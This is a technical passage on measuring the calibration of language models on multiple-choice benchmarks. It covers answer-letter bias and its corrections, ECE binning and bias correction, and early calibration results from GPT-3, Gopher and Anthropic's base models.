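Solved examples do a lot to fix the answer format, but they can make letter preference worse. With five examples, the range grew to 56.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B, and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the right answers in the examples may favour some letters. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tested computer science questions with examples whose answers favoured a single letter, and the smaller models lost the most accuracy. Varying the examples between questions is worthwhile because five examples cannot cover four letters evenly.

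A few random shuffles of the options are a weak test for letter preference. *Mind the Gap* tried five and found that they changed the results less than the choice between the bare letter and the token that includes a space. But every random shuffle leaves about a quarter of the right answers at each letter. A model biased towards A will therefore gain about the same number of questions from its bias in each shuffle, and lose about the same number, so its accuracy will look stable.

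### A worked example

Suppose that the content of the options, without any letter preference, supports A with 0.25, B with 0.45, and C and D with 0.15 each. Suppose also that the model has a letter prior, a fixed preference for letters whatever they stand for, of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. Zheng and colleagues assume that a model's letter probabilities are the product of these two parts, scaled to add up to 1:

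| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Letter prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Letter probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The model now picks A, although the content favours B. Anyone who knows the prior can undo this by dividing the letter probabilities by it, which gives 1.0, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing the results by their sum, 4.0, gives back 0.25, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15, so the answer is again B, with a confidence of 0.45.

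### Why a pooled reliability curve can hide it

If the content probabilities in the example are calibrated, the model's probability for A is 0.15 too high, its probability for B is 0.09 too low, and its probabilities for C and D are each 0.03 too low. The errors add up to zero on every question because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so letter preference always produces overconfidence on some letters and underconfidence on others. When these opposite errors occur at the same level of probability, they cancel out in a pooled curve.

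Here is an invented model that gives 400 answers at 60% confidence:

| Letter chosen | Answers | Right answers | At this letter the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 48 | overconfident |
| B | 100 | 60 | calibrated |
| C | 100 | 64 | underconfident |
| D | 100 | 68 | underconfident |
| All | 400 | 240 | calibrated |

The pooled point lies exactly on the diagonal, but separate curves for each chosen letter would show A below it and C and D above it.

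Figures from Zheng and colleagues suggest that gaps of this size occur in real base models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 right answers at each letter, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. In the test that moved the answers, it chose the right answer 68.2% of the time when it was at A and 41.2% when it was at D. If the same rates held here, about 171 of its 346 A answers were right (49%), compared with 103 of its 158 D answers (65%). This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments. But the model's calibration curves for A and D must differ unless it was also about 16 points less confident when it answered A.

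Splitting the answers by letter leaves fewer for each curve. The MMLU test set has about 3,500 questions per letter, which is enough, but a subject with 100 questions has only about 25 per letter. Counting every option, instead of just the top answer, gives each letter's curve one probability from every question. It also allows a quick check without a curve, because the model's average probability for each letter should equal the share of questions with that letter as the right answer.

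### Averaging over orders and correcting for the prior

The most direct remedy is to run the model on every order of the options and average the probabilities that each option receives. For four options this takes 24 runs per question. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by storing and reusing the model's computations for the question, but it takes a majority vote over the orders, which doesn't give the averaged probability that a reliability curve needs. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) describes a version with fewer runs, called CAPE, which averages the probabilities from ten random orders. Ten orders can't put each of four options at each letter equally often, so some letter preference may remain.

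Averaging over the four cyclic shifts takes four runs and puts every option at every letter once. In the worked example, option B gets 0.36, 0.62, 0.39 and 0.39 in the four orders. The averages for the four options are 0.25, 0.44, 0.15 and 0.15, so B has the highest. Averaging over all 24 orders would give the same result here, because the prior favours only one letter. In real models the two averages can differ, because an option's probability may also depend on which options are next to it.

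The cheapest remedy is PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose. It estimates the letter prior on a small sample of questions, often 5%, in three steps:

1. Run each sampled question in all four cyclic orders.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the orders, and apply a softmax to the four averages. Every option has stood at every letter once, so the content contributes equally to each average and drops out, leaving the prior.
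3. Average the priors of the sampled questions, and divide the letter probabilities of all the other questions by the result.

The cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question, and the method needs no answer key. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on MMLU for some of the base models, with the spread of accuracy across letters in brackets:

| Model | One order | PriDe, 5% sample | Four cyclic orders |
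|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 33.7 (18.5) | 35.3 (5.5) | 43.5 (4.7) |
| Llama 30B | 53.1 (8.5) | 54.0 (3.6) | 57.2 (3.2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.8 (23.0) | 40.2 (5.5) | 46.6 (6.1) |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 (4.1) | 64.3 (5.7) | 66.6 (2.5) |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 (6.7) | 52.3 (2.6) | 55.4 (5.0) |

PriDe removes much of the spread with almost no extra computation, except in Llama 2 70B, where the spread was already small and PriDe increased it. Cyclic averaging raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points across all 20 models, compared with 1.2 points for PriDe.

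Ok and colleagues found that PriDe raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average but left the flip rate unchanged. This is probably because much of the instability isn't a fixed preference for a letter. They compared PriDe with a method that runs each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. This method cut the flip rate by about 40% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points, so an answer that stays the same when the options are reordered isn't necessarily right.

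Multiplying each option's probabilities across the two orders can distort calibration. If two options get probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 in both orders, the products are 0.36 and 0.16, which become 0.69 and 0.31 when scaled to sum to 1. The model appears more confident, although the second order only repeated the first result. Taking the square root of each product before scaling avoids this.

All these methods also require checking the questions, because an option such as "both A and B" can change meaning when the other options move.

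### Why averaging can create underconfidence

If we average a model's probabilities for each answer over several orders of the options, the highest averaged probability is at most the average of the highest probabilities in the separate orders. It is lower whenever the model's top answer changes with the order. Averaging therefore lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged, and it usually raises accuracy.

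For an overconfident model, both changes help. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured this on two small post-trained Qwen3 models, using 300 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MMLU:

| Model and number of orders | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, one order | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, four cyclic orders | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 |
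| Qwen3 1.7B, one order | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, four cyclic orders | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 |

Discrimination also improved a little, with AUROC rising from 0.687 to 0.721 in the smaller model and from 0.777 to 0.796 in the larger one.

Averaging over option orders can also overcorrect. When Khan and colleagues stored the smaller model's weights at a much lower precision, the model answered A 78% of the time. Averaging over four orders lowered its mean confidence from 0.683 to 0.391 and raised its accuracy from 0.351 to 0.477, so it went from about 33 points overconfident to almost 9 points underconfident.

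Cyclic averaging can make a base model underconfident if it was already calibrated in one order. Suppose that Llama 2 70B had a mean confidence of 64.0% in the original order, equal to its accuracy. Averaging raised its accuracy to 66.6% and can't have raised its confidence, so it would have ended at least 2.6 points underconfident. Zheng and colleagues report much flatter probabilities after averaging, but the drop they give in this model's mean confidence, from 0.612 to 0.345, looks too large for a plain average, since only 17% of answers changed. PriDe barely changed the mean confidence, raising it to 0.617. Zheng and colleagues did not measure ECE for either method.

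Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then renormalising may flatten the probabilities less than a plain average does. In the worked example, it gives exactly 0.45 for option B, compared with 0.44 for the plain average. Khan and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of average, but they studied calibration only for the plain one. With either average, the resulting probabilities describe the model together with the averaging procedure, so a claim about the base model's own calibration also needs the curve from a single order.

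## Drawing the reliability curve and computing the calibration error

Running a model on a benchmark gives a table with one row per question, containing the four letter probabilities and the correct letter. The reliability curve and every measure of calibration error are computed from this table. The computation involves several choices, and for a model whose curve is near the diagonal, these can change the measured error by more than the model's true calibration error.

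### Bins, ECE and the Brier score

The usual recipe, as Zhu and colleagues set it out, has four steps:

1. For each question, take the highest letter probability as the confidence, and note whether that letter is right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width, and sort the answers into them by confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the average confidence and the share of right answers.
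4. Plot these two figures as one point per bin.

The expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |acc − conf|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of answers, n is the number in the bin, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The invented model from the first section gave 100 answers at each of 50%, 70% and 90% confidence and got 62, 70 and 78 right. The gaps between acc and conf are 0.12, 0 and 0.12, so its ECE is 0.08.

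The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them:

RMS error = √( Σ (n / N) × (acc − conf)² )

For the same model this is 0.098. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and a few large gaps raise it more than they raise the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues consider it better justified in theory but less common in the literature. Some statistical papers call the RMS version "ℓ2 ECE" or simply ECE, so the two are easy to confuse.

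Neither number shows the direction of the error. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. The invented model has a gap of zero, so the signed gap can't replace ECE.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

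Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − c)²

The invented model scores 0.215. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that this kind of score is the sum of the squared calibration error, here 0.010, and a sharpness term, here 0.206. The sharpness term is the average of acc × (1 − acc), which is small when the model is nearly always right at some confidence levels and nearly always wrong at others.

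### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins suit four-option questions poorly. The renormalised probability of the top letter is at least 0.25, so the lowest two of ten bins are always empty and the third can only contain answers between 0.25 and 0.3. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins because the lowest equal-width bins contain too few answers to be reliable. Equal-count bins are made by sorting the answers by confidence and dividing the list into groups of the same size.

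*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* also has a rule for the number of bins. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, adds 1 and rounds up, with a minimum of five. This gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions, and would give 15 for the MMLU test set and 8 for a subject with 100 questions.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared equal-width and equal-count bins on simulated answers with a known calibration error. They drew the confidence values from distributions fitted to the outputs of ten image classifiers. Equal-count bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true error. Most of the classifiers' answers had high confidence, so equal-width bins put most of them in the top bin and left too few in the others. The advantage of equal-count bins was smaller where confidence was more evenly spread, as it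 often is for a base model on hard questions.

Equal-count bins have weaknesses too. Where answers are sparse, a bin may cover a wide range of confidence. Answers with identical confidence can also end up in different bins. This matters for models that state their confidence in words, since they often give round numbers such as 90 and 95. Letter probabilities vary continuously, so they rarely produce ties. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) switched from 15 equal-width to 15 equal-count bins, and the median ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.073 to 0.123, while that of the small base model Qwen3 0.6B rose only from 0.144 to 0.151.

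The number of bins also affects the ECE. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of one set of confidence scores rises from 0.133 with 5 equal-width bins to 0.156 with 20, though the ranking of the three methods compared there stays the same. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU.

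Shifts of this size hardly matter when the error is large. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured Llama 3 on a translated MMLU, and the model's ECE on the non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins. But for a base model with an ECE of 0.02, a change of 0.01 from the choice of bins alone is half the reported error.

### Top-answer and all-option scoring

Suppose that on every question a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to its top letter and 0.10 to each of the other three, and its top letter is right 60% of the time. Under top-answer scoring, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

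All-option scoring treats each letter as a separate prediction. The correct answer is one of the other three letters on 40% of the questions, so each of them is right 13.3% of the time on average, a gap of 0.033. These letters make up three quarters of the predictions:

ECE = ¼ × 0.10 + ¾ × 0.033 = 0.05

Scoring every option gives half the error for the same probabilities and answers. More generally, if the top letter's confidence is too high by g and the other letters are too low by equal amounts, the all-option ECE is 2g divided by the number of options. This equals the top-answer ECE when there are two options and is a fifth of it when there are ten.

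All-option scoring also means the average signed gap is always zero, because the renormalised probabilities on each question add up to 1 and exactly one option is right. An overconfident model assigns too much probability to its top-ranked letters and too little to the rest, so the right end of the curve falls below the diagonal and the left end rises above it. With ten equal-count bins and four options, lower-ranked letters fill most of the bins, so only two or three points on the curve describe the answers the model would give.

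Kadavath and colleagues use both kinds of scoring. They plot their curves using every option, grouped into ten equal-count bins, but compute ECE using only the top answers, to match other papers. They note that this makes the ECE larger. Their ECE figures therefore can't be calculated from their curves. OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4, which a later section examines, also includes every option.

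The Brier score has the same two versions, and they can rank models in opposite orders. On top answers alone, the model above scores 0.25, while a model that guesses, giving every letter a probability of 0.25, gets a better (lower) score of 0.19. This version measures how well a model predicts whether its own answers are right, and a guesser's answers are predictably wrong. Summing over all four options, as lm-evaluation-harness does, ranks the two models correctly, with 0.75 for the guesser and 0.60 for the better model.

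*Beyond the Final Layer* reports a similar mismatch. Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 41.9%, but its Brier score in Chinese was nearly its best among the non-English languages. The paper advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is no better than guessing.

Another option is to bin each letter's probabilities separately and average the gaps, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes for classifiers in general. This can reveal a preference for certain letters. In the previous section's example of 400 answers at 60% confidence, the pooled ECE is zero, but the gaps for the four chosen letters are 0.12, 0, 0.04 and 0.08, an average of 0.06. The drawback is that each bin contains fewer predictions.

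### How much ECE chance alone produces

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of zero on a real test. If it gives ten answers at 70% confidence, it might get six or eight right instead of seven. Either result is a gap of 0.10, and because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel between bins.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In a bin of n answers with confidence p, the share of right answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. If confidence is spread evenly from 0.25 to 1, averaging over equal-count bins gives:

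ECE from chance ≈ 0.34 × √(number of bins / number of questions)

| Questions | ECE from chance, 10 bins | ECE from chance, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 14,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An ECE of 0.10 on a 100-question subject is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. Even on all of MMLU, the smallest published values are too close to the chance level to rank. The zero-shot and five-shot figures quoted earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.50% and 0.37%, are both below the approximate chance level in the table, which depends on the bins and on how confidence is spread. We can't tell from the difference between them whether solved examples improve calibration.

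Roelofs and colleagues found that sampling bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Chance moves the measured gap up about as often as down in a bin with a true gap of 0.20, but it can only increase the absolute gap when the true gap is zero. In their simulations, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. Those figures are for the RMS version, but they suggest that MMLU as a whole is just large enough to detect a 2% error and that a single subject is far too small.

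Simulation can also replace the rough formula. Each simulation uses the model's actual letter probabilities to draw a new "correct" letter for each question, which makes the model perfectly calibrated by construction, and then computes the ECE with the same bins. If the measured ECE is larger than 95% of the values from 1,000 simulations, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Bootstrap intervals

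A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of questions. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Compute the ECE on the new set.
3. Repeat both steps many times, and sort the results.
4. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

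Under all-option scoring, a question's four probabilities have to stay together because they are not independent. If the experimenter has recalibrated the model on the test questions, for instance by temperature scaling, they also have to repeat the recalibration for each new set.

Kong and colleagues report a range with each ECE. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.009 ± 0.007 on MMLU and 0.036 ± 0.023 on CommonsenseQA, a smaller test of everyday knowledge. A perfectly calibrated model would have about the same ECE on MMLU by chance.

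Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contain the true error too rarely, especially when that error is small. Resampling keeps the chance gaps in the original data and adds new ones. For the perfectly calibrated model with 100 questions, the ECE averages about 0.11 in the original data and about 0.15 in the resampled sets. An interval based on those sets will usually exclude the true value, which is zero.

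### Correcting the bias

The standard correction comes from meteorology and applies to the squared error. For a bin of n answers that all have confidence p, of which a share a is right, the corrected squared gap is:

(a − p)² − a(1 − a) / (n − 1)

The subtracted term estimates how much of the squared gap comes from chance. Suppose a bin has ten answers at confidence 0.70 and nine are right. The squared gap is 0.04, the correction is 0.01, and the result is 0.03. If only six are right, the squared gap is 0.01, the correction is 0.027, and the result is −0.017. Keeping negative values lets chance errors cancel across bins. If the total is slightly negative, it is best read as no detectable error.

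Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the number of samples needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins rather than the number of bins itself.

Ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, is harder to correct. Kumar and colleagues suggest redrawing each bin's accuracy from a normal distribution around the measured value, averaging the resulting ECEs, and treating the increase over the original ECE as the bias. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. Both versions correct only part of the bias for a perfectly calibrated model, because the measured gaps they start from already contain chance error. In the 100-question example, the correction would lower the average ECE from about 0.11 to about 0.07.

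Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data instead. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It had the least bias on their realistic simulated models, but the meteorologists' correction did better on perfectly calibrated ones, so that correction seems the better choice for a base model that may be close to calibrated. The method also assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which might not hold on a mixed collection such as BIG-bench, where the lowest confidences come only from tasks with many options.

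Sun and colleagues build a confidence interval around a closely related estimate. For each bin, they multiply the errors of every pair of different answers and average the products. These products average zero for a calibrated model, whereas an answer's own squared error is always positive. They show that the estimate varies much less when the model is calibrated, so one formula for the interval's width can't cover both cases. Their interval includes zero whenever the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model. A developer could then reasonably say that the test found no miscalibration, although a small test might have missed it.

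### What a low ECE can hide

Binning can also make ECE too low. Suppose a bin from 0.60 to 0.70 contains 100 answers at 0.61, of which 71 are right, and 100 answers at 0.69, of which 59 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin's gap is zero, even though confidence is 0.10 too low for the first group and 0.10 too high for the second.

Kumar and colleagues prove that binning never makes the calibration error look larger than it is and can hide nearly all of it. In their extreme case, the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, but this requires accuracy to jump up and down within each bin, which is unlikely for a language model. They also found a smaller effect in practice. For an image classifier tested on 25,000 pictures, the RMS error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

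More bins reduce this cancellation but increase the error from chance, so the best number of bins grows with the number of questions, as Roelofs and colleagues found in simulation. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises an upper bound on the total bias. A simple check is to compute the ECE with several numbers of bins. If the ECE rises no faster than chance would explain as bins are added, cancellation is probably not a serious problem.

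ECE also can't detect when a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, like the first section's forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy makes this problem easier to miss. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 99% confident has an ECE of only 0.04.

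### Calibration and discrimination

For this reason, ECE should be reported with a measure of discrimination, most commonly AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model with the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5. The invented model with three confidence levels scores only slightly higher, at 0.58.

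AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but if it is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.38.

Plaut and colleagues tested 15 post-trained chat models on MMLU and four other multiple-choice benchmarks. They used zero-shot prompts with two different wordings, let each model write its answer, and took the raw probability of the answer letter as the confidence. The calibration error is top-answer ECE with ten equal-count bins, averaged over the benchmarks and wordings. The table shows some of their results, all in percent:

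| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | 7.8 | 52.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 38.4 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1 | 32.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 22.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 9.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 16.7 | 84.2 |

Most of the models were badly overconfident, with confidence above 95% on answers that were right only 60% of the time. Even so, their confidence was usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Across the 15 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with AUROC but only −0.07 with calibration error.

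A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities are useful. Falcon 7B has the lowest error of all 15 models, but its AUROC is close to 50%, so its confidence hardly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so Falcon 7B's average confidence was at most about 37%, which was close to its low accuracy. GPT-4o has twice the calibration error, but its probabilities are far more useful.

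Discrimination is valuable because a small labelled sample can make up for poor calibration. Plaut and colleagues let the models leave questions blank, and gave 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, a calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above two thirds. They instead chose a threshold for these models using 20 questions with known answers. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions, but GPT-4o gained only 1.5.

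The study provides less evidence about what post-training does to a base model. Plaut and colleagues left out base models because many would not consistently answer in the right format. They could have avoided this problem by reading the letter probabilities directly instead of waiting for a written answer. Their view that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it therefore relies on a comparison with different base models, which Kadavath and colleagues tested. This view is plausible, but the results from the 15 models can't confirm it on their own.

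### Checking whether two ECE values are comparable

The safest comparison is to recompute both values from the letter probabilities with the same code. When only the published figures are available, they are comparable if all of the following hold:

- **Questions:** Both figures cover the same questions.
- **Probabilities:** Both use raw probabilities or both use renormalised ones, with similar prompts and the same treatment of option order.
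- **Scoring:** Both count only the top answer, or both count every option. With four options, all-option ECE can be half of top-answer ECE.
- **Formula:** Both average absolute gaps. An "ℓ2 ECE" is an RMS error, which is usually larger.
- **Bins:** Both use the same kind and number of bins. Otherwise, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may come from the bins alone.
- **Pooling:** Both pool the questions before binning, or both average over the same subjects. MMLU has about 250 test questions per subject, so averaging 57 separate ECEs would give even a perfectly calibrated model about 0.07 or more, compared with about 0.01 for the pooled questions.
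- **Sample size:** Both use about the same number of questions, or both correct for bias.
- **Sampling error:** The difference is larger than chance would explain. If both models answered the same questions, the best check is to bootstrap the difference, using the same resampled questions for both models each time.
- **Accuracy and AUROC:** Both models do better than guessing, and both reports give AUROC. Without it, the lower ECE may belong to a model like Falcon 7B.

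## The first large-model measurements, from GPT-3 to Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model

In 2020, published evidence suggested that language models were badly calibrated on exam questions. By 2022, Anthropic had reported a base model whose reliability curves ran close to the diagonal on several benchmarks. Researchers changed the models, the prompts and the scoring between those dates, so working out what caused the improvement takes some care.

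### Question-answering models in 2020

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of the largest public models were well calibrated on question answering. They called the answer "a relatively emphatic no". Their main models were T5, which had learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. The prompts listed the options as (A), (B) and so on, but the researchers scored the full text of each option and then divided by the total for all the options. They also counted every option in the ECE, not just the top answer. MMLU, which had just come out, was one of their test sets:

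| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on MMLU | ECE, all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 27.4% | 23.5% |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 43.7% | 22.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 47.9% | 17.5% |

These figures understate the errors, because all-option scoring roughly halves the error of an overconfident model on four-option questions. An ECE of 22.2% corresponds to a gap of about 44 points between confidence and accuracy on the top answers. The smaller UnifiedQA model got 44% of the questions right, so its average confidence must have been nearly 90%. This fits Jiang and colleagues' observation that most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, UnifiedQA gave "respiration" a probability that rounds to 100% and "photosynthesis" one that rounds to zero.

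These results support few conclusions about base models, because T5 did little better than guessing and UnifiedQA is not a base model. The study's only ordinary next-token predictor, a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 27.2% and an ECE of 24.4% on a group of other multiple-choice datasets. After the same question-answering training as UnifiedQA, its accuracy rose to 41.4% but its calibration barely changed, with an ECE of 24.3%.

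Scoring the full text may have contributed to the errors. In one example, the right answer, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option, which lowered the ECE on MMLU from 14.4% to 12.2% in a version of UnifiedQA that they had already fine-tuned for better calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, lowered it to 7.5% without changing the accuracy. Wording seems to have been a smaller problem than overly extreme probabilities.

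### GPT-3 on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues included a calibration test of GPT-3 in the paper that introduced MMLU. They used four sizes of the model through OpenAI's public interface. The three smaller ones, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%, so their calibration would not have been very informative. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% five-shot.

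Each prompt began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject and ended with "Answer: ". For the five-shot runs, the researchers added the subject's five standard examples after the opening line. These examples are the same for every question in the subject and don't come from the test set. After each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D".

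They did not draw a reliability curve. Instead, they computed GPT-3's average confidence and its accuracy in each of the 57 subjects and compared the two:

| Prompt | Largest gap in any subject | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 24 points | 0.63 |
| Five-shot | 14 points | 0.81 |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated, and only somewhat better calibrated when given examples. The zero-shot result supports this. The five-shot result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest of 57 gaps would be sizeable even for a calibrated model. In a subject with 100 questions, chance alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of about 5 points, and many MMLU subjects are not much bigger. A rough calculation puts the expected largest gap at around 10 points even if GPT-3 were perfectly calibrated in every subject.

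The correlation would be perfect even if a model's confidence were exactly 20 points too high in every subject, so it measures something slightly different from calibration. The rise from 0.63 to 0.81 shows that, with examples in the prompt, GPT-3's confidence was a better guide to which subjects it was good at.

The test also misses errors that cancel within a subject, so a subject's gap is only a lower bound on its ECE. Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish an ECE for MMLU as a whole, so readers can't compare GPT-3's overall ECE with those of later models from this paper alone.

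GPT-3 gave some wrong answers with very high confidence. When asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that when GPT-3 was confidently wrong, its answer would often have been right for a similar question.

### Other evidence on GPT-3's probabilities

Research on other tasks also found that GPT-3's answer probabilities were skewed. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) corrected for the model's preference for certain answers by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A", and adjusting the probabilities until every answer to that input was equally likely. On sorting news articles by topic, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt, and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four. These are gains in accuracy rather than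 calibration, and the tasks are not exams. But if one correction can change that many answers, the uncorrected probabilities were probably poor estimates of the chance of being right. A preference for certain answer letters would skew the probabilities on MMLU in the same way.

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reported more positive results on open-ended questions. GPT-3 was better calibrated than a smaller system trained specifically for question answering, and its calibration errors were mostly overconfidence. Its confidence also separated good answers from bad ones fairly well. On one dataset, the 10% of answers in which GPT-3 was most confident were right 83.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the specialised system, although the two had similar overall accuracy.

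In this study, going from two examples to 64 raised accuracy by 5.8 points but made calibration worse. On MMLU, GPT-3 may mainly have learned the answer format from the first few examples. Once a model has learned the format, there is less reason to expect further examples to improve its probabilities.

### Gopher and BIG-bench

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported the first encouraging calibration result for a large base model. The paper introduced Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that got 60.0% on MMLU with five examples. A single sentence in the appendix states that Gopher's predictions on MMLU are calibrated and refers to a plot with one point per topic. The appendix doesn't give a calibration error.

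The prompt differed from the one for GPT-3 in several ways. It opened by saying that a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" was answering questions about the subject. The options had labels in parentheses, and the solved examples gave the letter followed by the full text of the correct option. The researchers compared the probabilities of " (A)", " (B)" and so on as continuations of "Answer:". The space and parentheses are the same in every candidate, so any difference in probability comes from the letter.

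Since the plot has one point per topic, it seems to be the same kind of test that GPT-3 had failed, on the same questions and also with five examples. That makes Gopher the closest comparison with GPT-3 from this period. Both tests can miss errors within a topic, because those errors can cancel out. And without a number, "calibrated" could mean a largest gap of 5 points or 12.

The paper that introduced BIG-bench, by Srivastava and colleagues (2022), analysed the calibration of a wide range of models. Kadavath and colleagues summarise its main finding as an improvement with model size. They add that it counted only the top answer of each question. They also describe the default BIG-bench prompt, which puts the word "choice:" before each option, without a letter, and requires the model to write out the whole answer:

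```
Question: How many numbers does the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contain?
choice: 75
choice: 76
choice: 22
choice: 23
Answer:
```

This resembles what Jiang and colleagues did with T5, because the model's input includes all the options but each option's score depends on its full text.

### Anthropic's models and prompt

Kadavath and colleagues say that the Gopher result led them to try a variety of multiple-choice formats. They tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens, of which about 10% were code. They left out smaller models because those did poorly on many of the benchmarks. The format they settled on is close to Gopher's:

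```
Question: How many numbers does the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contain?
Choices:
(A) 75
(B) 76
(C) 22
(D) 23
Answer:
```

The model answers with only the option's label, such as "(B)". The reliability curves include the probabilities of all the options, sorted into ten bins of equal size, while the ECE counts only the top answer.

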